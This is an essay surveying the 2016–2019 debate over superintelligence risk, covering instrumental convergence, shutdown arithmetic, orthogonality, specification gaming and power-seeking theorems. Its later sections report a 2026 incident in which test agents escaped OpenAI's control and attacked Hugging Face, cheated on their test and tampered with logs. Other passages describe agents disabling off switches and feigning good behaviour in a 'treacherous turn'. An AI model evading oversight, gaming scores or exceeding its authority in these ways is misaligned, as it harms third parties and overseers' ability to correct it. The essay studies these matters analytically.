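# The case against superintelligence risk in the late 2010s, and what the arguments on both sides rest on

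## The question and the state of AI between 2016 and 2019

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Between about 2016 and 2019, AI researchers, psychologists and technology executives argued in public over whether to worry about such a machine. Some thought it could end human control of the future, or human life, and wanted research on prevention to begin at once. Others thought that superintelligence was too remote, or the idea too confused, to worry about, and that it drew attention away from existing harms such as software that manipulated its users, decisions that nobody could explain, and bias against particular groups.

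The argument grew out of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom reasoned that a machine far more capable than people would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it. A misspecified objective, one that leaves out something its designers care about, could then do damage that nobody could stop. He wrote that a plausible default outcome was existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

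Famous people repeated the warning. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who thought true AI "utterly implausible", collected some of their statements in *Should we be afraid of AI?*. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", Bill Gates later said he too was concerned about superintelligence, and Elon Musk called AI a candidate for our biggest existential threat. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes a private dinner at which Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

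None of these three was an AI researcher, a point sceptics emphasised. Stuart Russell, who taught computer science at Berkeley and had co-written the field's standard textbook, was one. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, listed others who took extreme outcomes seriously, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning.

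The sceptics had comparable credentials. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellow researchers in 2016 and concluded that few of them saw a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded the robot maker iRobot, listed the mistakes he saw in forecasts of AI. François Chollet, the author of a popular programming library for neural networks, argued in a November 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. In a March 2018 essay, he wrote that he worried instead about the use of AI to manipulate people. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, compared AI takeover with climate change and nuclear war and called it the "more dubious"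 danger.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don’t Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American in 2019. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had just written a general guide to AI, published *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* the same year. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the widely remembered comparison between worrying about superintelligence and worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quoted the comparison in order to answer it.

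### Four claims in one quarrel

Ng's joke combines several claims: Mars is not crowded, it won't be for a very long time, and so nobody needs to plan for crowding there. People on both sides of the AI dispute also combined claims, four of which are better considered separately: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it would be dangerous by default (unless its makers prevent it), and that work on the danger should start now. If superintelligence is impossible, there is nothing to prepare for, but someone who thinks it is possible can accept some of the other claims and reject others, as most of the main writers did.

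Etzioni's poll shows how a question about timing can be mistaken for one about danger. He asked one question, about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% of his 80 respondents chose "more than 25 years" and another 25% chose "never". Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon, and his article appeared under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about a threat at all. They were plainly right, because a predicted date is evidence of how near superintelligence is, not of how dangerous it would be. They also pointed out that Bostrom had expressly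 declined to claim that a breakthrough was close, and that he thought the expert surveys in his own book gave too little weight to late dates.

Russell believed that superintelligence was possible, probably not near, dangerous by default, and worth working on now. Etzioni's view was closer to Russell's than their exchange suggests. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but denied that it was urgent or imminent. Neither man expected superintelligence within 25 years. They disagreed about whether a danger that distant called for work in 2016.

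Mitchell's main objection to Russell's argument concerned the nature of intelligence. She thought general AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away, but evidence of faster progress would not have answered her objection. She argued that general intelligence requires common sense and social judgment, and that a machine's goals would develop along with them. A machine with those abilities would not solve climate change by killing everyone. She also suspected that superintelligence free of human limitations "may be a myth", though she said she could not prove it.

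LeCun's position is harder to classify. Alexander quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising were very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was in wide use. He accepted some early work while denying that the danger was near or likely. By 2019 he and Zador were writing in Scientific American that takeover scenarios distract from more mundane and far more likely risks. The two positions are compatible if a few specialists can think about precautions without the subject dominating public discussion, but his emphasis had certainly changed.

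From statements like LeCun's, Alexander drew the conclusion that believers and sceptics did not really differ over when human-level AI would come, only over when to start preparing. That was a fair reading of LeCun and Etzioni. It does not fit Mitchell, who rejected the account of the danger itself, and it does not fit those who doubted that superintelligence could exist. Russell found such a doubt in a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field's future, which said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". He complained that the report offered no evidence for this. (The sentence concerned "a race of superhuman robots", which is a rather more specific thing than superintelligence.)

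The four claims also match divisions that others have drawn. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted several dozen objections into families, including separate entries for the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that it is too far off, that it probably won't be catastrophic, and that nobody can usefully work on the problem today. Yampolskiy severely criticised the sceptics and compared some of them to people who deny climate change, so his explanations of why they held their views need caution, but his list of their arguments is still useful.

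### How the systems learned

Nearly everyone agreed that the AI systems of 2016 were narrow, and much of the disagreement was about what that implied. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks and does not transfer its skill to others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, though writers used the term differently. Brooks used it to mean autonomous agents "that operate much like beings in the world", which is a much higher standard than passing intellectual tests.

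Most of those systems used deep learning. A deep network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training program compares each answer with the correct one, expresses the error as a single number L, and calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then reduces the error by replacing each w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. After many such steps, the network often gives good answers for new photographs, provided they resemble the ones used in training.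 The network's rules come from this process and not from a programmer, so nobody can simply look them up.

Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the correct answer at each step. A program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total of future rewards as large as possible. Designers usually count later rewards for less, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. The program learns by trial and error, and the reward for a good move may come hundreds of moves later, so it needs an enormous number of attempts. In the 2010s, these attempts mostly took place in games and simulators, where failure does no harm. Russell stressed that these algorithms accept any reward signal, which leaves the designer to choose a sensible one. Reinforcement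 learning combines easily with deep learning, since a deep network can serve as the policy, with the rewards driving the changes to its weights.

### What the systems did

Image classifiers, which score a photograph against a fixed list of labels, were the first great success of deep learning. The best-known training collection, ImageNet, gave its contestants about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, with labels checked by hand. Captioning systems added a second network that produced a sentence, and they learned from photographs for which people had written descriptions. Brooks used such systems to illustrate the mistake of assuming that a program knows what a person who gave the same answer would know. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they know roughly how far one can throw a Frisbee and whether one can eat it. A program that produced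 the same words could answer neither question. Researchers were building other systems that answered questions about pictures, but those needed their own training sets of questions and answers.

DeepMind's Atari players, which the company described in *Nature* in 2015, needed much less help. Each player received four recent screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with changes in the score, and produced a joystick action. Nobody labelled good moves. DeepMind used the same network design and settings to train a player for each of 49 games, and 29 of them reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. However, each game required new training, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play, and skill learned on one game did not transfer to another.

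AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its networks estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used those estimates to explore possible continuations. DeepMind first trained the system on about 30 million positions from games between people, describing each position with features its engineers had chosen, and then improved it by having it play against copies of itself. In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero did without the human games and the hand-picked features. It began with random moves, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee.

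A successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess. Washington Legal Foundation's *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019) reports that in a hundred games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The article gives little weight to the wider implications, citing Mitchell's observation that AI excels where the rules are clear and the reward is simple.

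Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about superintelligence for two decades, read the Go results differently. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he noted that a talented human who reinvented Go alone, without centuries of other people's games to draw on, could not expect to beat even a first-rank professional. AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to surpass all of that accumulated knowledge in three days. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should assume a sharp line between this problem and the more general ones that humans solve, and remarked that human civilization also taught itself.

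The Go programs count against only part of the sceptics' case. Brooks had written in 2017 that machine learning needed special training data and "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain". That description already fit the Atari-playing programs poorly, and it fit AlphaZero, which used one method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, even less well. The programs did not answer his other complaint, that a small change in the rules would disrupt AlphaGo's play but not a human's. People could retrain the program for the new rules, but it could not adjust from a description of them. People also still supplied a complete set of rules, a perfect simulator in which to play millions of games, and an indisputable verdict on who had won, all of which are seldom available in real life.

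Between 2016 and 2019, AI changed most in its handling of language. Reading-comprehension models took a paragraph and a question and marked the words in the paragraph that answered it. The standard test, which Stanford researchers released in 2016, had more than 100,000 questions that paid workers had written about Wikipedia articles. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft slightly exceeded the human score for exact matches, a little over 82%, and news outlets reported that machines now read better than people. Brooks, following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, would have called "reading" a suitcase word, one that carries many meanings. Every answer in the test appeared word for word in the paragraph, and rephrased or misleading passages soon showed how much the models depended on this.

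In February 2019 the San Francisco company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict what comes next in a text. It learned from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. Nobody wrote questions or labelled answers for it. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fluent English, though it often strayed from the subject or contradicted itself. It could also attempt tasks it had not been trained for. If a user typed an article followed by "TL;DR", an internet abbreviation used to introduce a summary, the model produced a rough summary. By OpenAI's measurements, these summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

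A reader in 2019 could reasonably take that last result as evidence of limits or of progress. The summaries were bad, and Mitchell had good reason to write that November that the best machines remained far below humans outside fairly narrow domains. But a single network could now produce summaries, translations and answers to questions without being trained specifically for any of these tasks, which the image classifiers and Go programs had never done.

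### Two ways to judge an argument

A reader in late 2026 knows things the participants in this dispute did not, and can judge an argument by two standards. The first is how strong it was on the evidence of its day, meaning whether its facts were right and its conclusion followed. The second is whether its predictions have come true since. The two can differ. MIRI's reply to Chollet points out that "an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument," and a careful argument can also lead to a forecast that fails.

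Dafoe and Russell cite an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's forecast was badly wrong, but he had some grounds for it, since the experiments he knew of used far more energy than they released. He erred in treating the reactions he knew as a guide to all possible reactions.

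Brooks's Frisbee example was also accurate about the captioning programs of 2017, and he was right to warn against inferring broad competence from one performance. But within about six years, people could show a commercial chatbot a photograph, ask the kind of questions Brooks raised, and usually get sensible answers. That counts against anyone who took the earlier programs' failure as a sign that such answers were generations away.

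There is not yet much evidence for judging some of the claims. An early arrival of general AI could refute Mitchell's forecast of "many decades, if not centuries", but seven years is too short a time to confirm it. The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous by default concerns a machine that did not exist in 2019, and the absence of a catastrophe since then is little evidence of what such a machine would do. The advice to start work early should be judged mainly by what people knew when they gave it, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns.

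## Why a capable system might be dangerous, and the objections to that argument

Bostrom and Russell did not argue that a machine would come to hate people or crave power. They worried about a machine that pursues its objective very well when the objective differs from what people want. Russell traced the danger to what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. The argument has four premises:

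1. People will misspecify the objective, because nobody can write down everything they care about.
2. A capable optimiser will exploit the gap between the objective it has and the one people meant.
3. Shutdown would prevent the system from achieving its objective and extra resources would help it, so the system will avoid shutdown and gather resources, and people will be in its way.
4. People will be unable to stop the system or correct its objective.

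Only the claim that people cannot intervene requires superhuman ability. Designers can misspecify any machine's objective, and even simple programs exploit such mistakes. Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources require goal-directed planning, in which the system predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that serve its objective. A system that plans this way could try to protect itself without being capable enough to succeed.

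Greater ability makes a misspecified objective more harmful. Suppose a program assigns a factory's ten workers either to production or to cleaning up waste, and the value to the owner is the number of producers multiplied by the number of cleaners. With five of each, the value is 25. Now suppose the program's objective counts only producers. A weak program that manages to move just one worker from cleaning to production lowers the value only slightly, to 24 (6 × 4). A stronger program moves all five cleaners, which reduces the value to zero (10 × 0).

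In the Future of Life Institute's podcast debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell made the general point that an optimiser tends to push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme, because doing so achieves slightly more of what the objective includes. Adding more goals reduces the risk, but Russell doubted that anyone could complete the list. He said that people leave the colour of the sky off lists of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset to find it orange with pink stripes.

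Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It implies that nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to replace a bad goal with a better one. Russell gave the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver. The thesis concerns only what is possible, while most of the better criticism concerns how often engineers would actually produce a brilliant machine with a terrible goal.

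### The arithmetic of shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Suppose an agent gets 100 units of reward for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, but doing so reduces its reward by 5, leaving 95. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. More generally, if the task is worth V, the chance of shutdown is p, and preventing shutdown reduces the reward by c, the agent gains by preventing shutdown whenever pV is greater than c.

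Designers could add a penalty for touching the switch. Here, any penalty above 15 would reverse the choice. But if the task were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 195, and it would cover only the ways of avoiding shutdown that the designers had thought of.

The example assumes that the agent's model of the world includes its own shutdown as a possible event, and that the agent plans using that model. The well-known AI systems of the 2010s did not meet these conditions. Image classifiers take no actions. DeepMind's Atari players learned which joystick movements led to points, but nothing on the screen represented the computer they ran on. AlphaGo planned only over positions on a Go board, so its plans could not include preventing a shutdown. A sceptic in 2017 could truthfully say that no prominent AI system would behave like the agent in the example, though Russell could correctly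 reply that the calculation would apply to any system that met the conditions.

### Drives, subgoals and an argument on Facebook

LeCun and Zador thought that people who feared a takeover were projecting their own evolutionary history onto machines. In Scientific American, they argued that intelligence helped our ancestors dominate one another but does not produce the urge to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, while female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Machines never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct. In Popular Science, Pinker likewise blamed the fear on confusing intelligence with a will to power. In his debate with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, he added that an iPhone takes no steps to stop its owner from dropping it in a toilet,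 and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

These examples count against the idea that intelligence brings a survival instinct, but Bostrom and Russell did not rely on that idea. An iPhone makes no plans, and a bee's death serves the goal that evolution gave it. The agent in the calculation protects its switch because it gets more reward that way, and it would destroy itself just as readily if that brought more reward.

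LeCun, Zador and Pinker also accepted the orthogonality thesis, or something very close to it. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal, and Pinker called the thesis a fancy name for a distinction that the philosopher David Hume drew in the 18th century. They therefore could not count on a machine's intelligence to keep its goals decent, and relied on its designers to do so.

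LeCun defended that reliance on Facebook in September 2019, when he posted the Scientific American article and Russell joined the discussion. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small the chance of interruption, the best plan includes pressing the button. (This is because pressing it costs nothing in Russell's version. With the cost of 5 used above, an agent with a task worth 100 would leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown were below 5%.)

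Zador objected that attacking people is rarely a good plan, since they retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable barrier around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no further reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. If a machine's objective caused trouble, engineers could add new terms to it, which he considered easier than changing a person's values. As a last resort, they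 could build a second machine specialised in defeating the first.

A robot whose objective ends when it delivers the coffee is safer than one whose objective never ends, but it still has a reason to protect itself until then. Many valuable jobs, such as running a power grid, also have no natural end. The policing machine is less reassuring, since it would need weapons and an objective of its own, and people could get that objective wrong too.

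LeCun argued mostly that people could correct mistakes as they appeared. Russell replied that Facebook, by LeCun's own account, had given a very powerful system the wrong objective when it maximised clicks. LeCun regarded the company's later change of objective as ordinary engineering. Correcting mistakes this way works well as long as people survive the first one and the system does not obstruct the correction. An agent that prevents people from switching it off because shutdown would reduce its reward has the same reason to prevent them from changing its objective. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who was trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk.

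LeCun also pointed out that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system on an objective in advance, and the system did not use that objective when it ran. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, so he considered the debate premature. He was right about the systems of 2019, but someone who does not know how such a machine will work has little basis for promising that its safeguards will be simple.

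### Whether a clever machine would understand what people meant

Brooks attacked the orthogonality thesis directly. Russell quotes him as saying that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing people problems. Mitchell went further. She thought a machine's goals would develop along with its common sense, which implied that nobody could simply "insert" an objective.

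Russell answered Brooks that a machine might fully understand the problems and still have no reason to avoid them, because its objective left them out. That is correct, and con artists similarly understand their victims without wishing them well. But Russell's reply does not fully answer Mitchell, whose claim was about how general intelligence has to develop. The possibility of a clever machine with alien goals does not show that any realistic process would create one, though Mitchell's claim was no better supported.

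Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Mitchell's intuition a firmer basis. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he rejected the simple objection that a smart machine would know better, but he also rejected the picture of engineers who first build a superintelligent machine and then look for a goal to put in it. In machine learning, the same training gives a system both its abilities and its apparent goals.

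Garfinkel's example was a house-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it will throw away dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers will notice this long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and nobody will buy it. To make a robot worth selling, they first need better ways to convey what people want, for instance by having people rate its behaviour. On this account, developers can't make useful machines without getting better at giving them the right goals, so they may not have to solve that problem separately before machines become superintelligent.

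He himself saw the argument's weak point, which is that although the faults of a cleaning robot are obvious, those of a program that plans cities might take years to appear. Developers might learn just enough about conveying goals to make such a program look good, then use it widely while it was still subtly wrong.

Garfinkel's account fits the chatbots of the 2020s fairly well, since much of their usefulness comes from training on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers helped develop. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad tried one of Russell's examples on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Russell's story, a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. GPT-4o suggested ordinary research strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting everyone,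 it refused and gave moral reasons.

A model's right answers in conversation are good evidence that an advanced system need not take instructions absurdly literally. They are weaker evidence about what such a system would do during a long task, because a model can still act differently when it has tools and a reward is at stake.

### Switches, tests and the culture of safety

According to Russell, perhaps the most common response among AI researchers was "we can always just switch it off." Alan Turing had considered the idea long before but didn't put much faith in it. Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch, and that relying on it was like expecting to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

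The comparison holds only for a machine that surpasses people in the world at large as clearly as AlphaGo does at Go. Russell recognized how demanding this condition is. In the debate published by the Future of Life Institute, he listed the advantages a Go program has, including a view of the whole board and only a few hundred moves to choose from. Pinker used such difficulties to argue against him. He argued that a machine would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which take time, and would face people whose reactions nobody can predict. In his view, the complexity that prevents engineers from foreseeing every failure would also disrupt the machine's plans.

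Pinker's point is a strong objection to stories in which a takeover succeeds without setbacks. But a machine would not need to foresee everything to win. Russell gave the example of the first Gulf War, in which Iraqi forces could not respond as quickly as the Americans made decisions.

Pinker also trusted engineers to test what they built and to design for more than one goal. Even a car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter, because its designers care about more than getting somewhere. He thought that giving an untested machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure was so plainly moronic that nobody needed a warning against it. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, since any set of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking can still be wrong. He also had less faith in tests, because Intel had tried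 billions of multiplications on its Pentium chip and missed a fault in the multiplication circuit, and testing how a powerful machine would interact with the whole world is far harder.

Russell said that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, as he was doing. This is his best reply to Pinker, because a good safety record is not evidence that warnings are unnecessary if the warnings helped to produce it.

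Despite his strong rhetoric, Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or severely restrict further development. Garfinkel similarly argued, in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, that if abilities grow gradually, lesser failures should appear before catastrophic ones.

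Bostrom had described how the warnings might not come. In a "treacherous turn", a system behaves well while it is weak because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. Garfinkel answered that deception takes practice. Children lie often and get caught, and among millions of AI systems, some would surely lie badly enough for people to notice. This argument depends on gradual progress, as he acknowledged, and would be much less reassuring if AI could rapidly improve itself.

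### Machines that are unsure of their objectives

Russell's own remedy was to replace the fixed objective with machines that try to do what people want but start out uncertain about what that is. To see why this might help, suppose a machine has a plan with an 80% chance of benefiting its owner by 100 and a 20% chance of harming her by 200. Only the owner can tell which it will be, and she will switch the machine off if the plan is harmful.

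If the machine disables the switch, which reduces the benefit by 5, and goes ahead, her expected benefit is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 − 5 = 35. If it leaves the switch alone, she prevents the harm, and her expected benefit is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The chance of shutdown is 20%, as it was for the agent with the fixed objective, but this machine does better by allowing shutdown.

The result depends on the owner's judgment. If she switched the machine off at random 20% of the time, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.8 × 40 = 32, where 40 is the average value of the plan, so the machine would do better to disable the switch and get 35. A machine that became certain of her wishes, rightly or wrongly, would also lose its reason to defer to her.

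In the debate published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell also acknowledged that because people's preferences change, it might be easier for a machine to alter what they want than to provide it. Almost any useful action influences people a little, and nobody knew how to separate reasonable influence from unreasonable. He called these really difficult research problems and was not optimistic about an easy solution. His proposal gave researchers something specific to work on but did not include a safe design that engineers could build.

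### Whether agents would actually seek power

Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence in 2019, later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* about the Facebook debate, in which Russell, LeCun and the others had argued about whether dangerous subgoals would arise. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or that training would produce a power-seeking agent.

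He and four colleagues published an answer to part of that question in 2021. Suppose an agent can shut down, or go through a door and finish in either of two other states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six different orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of these orders, and going through the door is better in the other four. With 99 outcomes behind the door, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders. Shutdown closes nearly all of an agent's options, and they proved more generally that the agent does better by keeping its options open for most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes.

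Garfinkel had already criticised arguments that predict what will be built by counting possible designs. He told Lempel and colleagues that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody should expect to board such a plane. Engineers choose designs for a purpose, and a prediction has to account for that.

Thorstad made a similar criticism of Turner's theorems. A man who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Under most ways of shuffling the values he places on those outcomes, he would prefer a crime, but that is almost no evidence about what he will do. Thorstad also replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there.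 That would give engineers an easy way to make agents harmless, but the right conclusion is surely that counting states is a bad guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad's more important contribution was to separate three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The third is that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, and he works for a salary, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law.

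In the shutdown calculation, too, the agent chooses 95 over 80 because its objective includes only the task and the loss from disabling the switch. If disabling the switch also hurt someone, and the agent counted that as a loss of 1,000, it would leave the switch alone. For a catastrophe to follow, training has to leave an agent with very little concern for human welfare, or with some other goal strong enough to outweigh it.

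Russell therefore overstated his case when he wrote that self-preservation and resource acquisition would arise as subgoals of "any objective we do build in". For some objectives they will not arise, and for others they will be too weak to matter. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Agents that would do so might still be likely, for reasons that nobody has proved. The classic argument was a good reason to investigate the danger in 2019, but it was never enough to support a confident forecast of disaster.

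### What AI systems have done

By 2019, researchers had many examples of programs exploiting misspecified objectives. Thorstad describes a 2017 study in which an agent earned more reward the fewer unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red brick's height, so it learned to tip the red brick on end. Garfinkel mentioned a robotic gripper that appeared to be holding an object when it was not, and considered this a low-level version of deception.

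These cases support the first half of the argument, that people misspecify objectives and optimisers exploit the mistake, but they are weak evidence for the rest. The tomato world was a tiny simulated grid, and its designers included the bucket to see what an agent would do with it. None of these programs was planning to avoid being shut down, and people could correct each one by changing the reward or stopping the experiment.

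In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

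Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over seven days. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat throughout the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that some of its own agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

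The OpenAI incident resembles Russell's argument much more closely than the tomato experiment does. The developers wanted to measure an ability, the score was an imperfect measure of it, and the agents tried to raise the score. They made plans over several days, and neither the limits of the test nor another company's property stopped them. In 2019, LeCun thought only ridiculously stupid people would give a powerful machine a bad objective without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's engineers are not stupid, but their safeguards failed. Pinker's advice to test a system before giving it control of anything was sound, but in this case the harm happened during the test.

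The incident also bears on Brooks's belief that a sufficiently clever program would understand the trouble it was causing. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that called the activity malicious and declined to take part, while many others carried on. These systems seem to have been capable of understanding the problem, but that understanding did not reliably govern what they did.

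None of this was an attempt to take power from humanity. As Greenblatt describes it, the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. Their interest in the score is enough to explain why they broke rules, and it gives no reason to think they would have sought control of anything unrelated to it. People could also still investigate the agents and change how they trained them. The attack is evidence that agents will sometimes pursue an objective in ways that harm other people, but there is still no real example to support Thorstad's strongest claim, about pursuit to the point of permanent human disempowerment.

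The cause of the behaviour is also uncertain. The agents may have learned in training to value high scores, or the test may have encouraged them to treat any obstacle as part of the exercise, and these explanations have different implications for later systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to find the cause. Garfinkel was right to expect failures short of catastrophe, but his optimism also depended on developers learning from them before building much more capable systems. That will be difficult if nobody can establish why the agents behaved as they did.

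## The argument from the limits of deep learning

Many sceptics thought nobody was close to building a superintelligent machine, so they did not need to settle what one would do. They usually argued that deep learning lacked abilities that any general intelligence must have, and that no foreseeable method would supply them. They concluded that general AI was far off and superintelligence further still.

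By 2018, experiments had given good support to the claim that deep learning lacked something. It is also plausible that a general intelligence needs abilities such as learning a new word from its definition. The argument depends mostly on a further claim, that no known method would supply the missing ability. This is the hardest claim to support, because it concerns what known methods would do if people developed them further. It can also lead people to infer that a solution will take a long time because nobody knows how to find one, but someone who has no idea how to solve a problem usually has little idea when a solution will come.

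Brooks came close to that slide in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that research on AGI was mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that AI had faced for at least 50 years. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event, 30 years in the making, and said that no law determines how often such events happen. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumed steady progress, but it equally undermines confidence that the next such event is decades away.

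### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus (2018) drew up the most detailed list of deep learning's limits, describing ten in *Deep Learning*. He was a psychologist at New York University who had also led researchers at a machine-learning start-up.

Two of these limits concern what a network needs in order to learn. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you can work out at once whether your best friend has one. Deep learning had no way to use such a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. It also made little use of what people already knew. Researchers trained one network to predict how towers of blocks fall without giving it Newton's laws, so it had to learn the physics from pixels.

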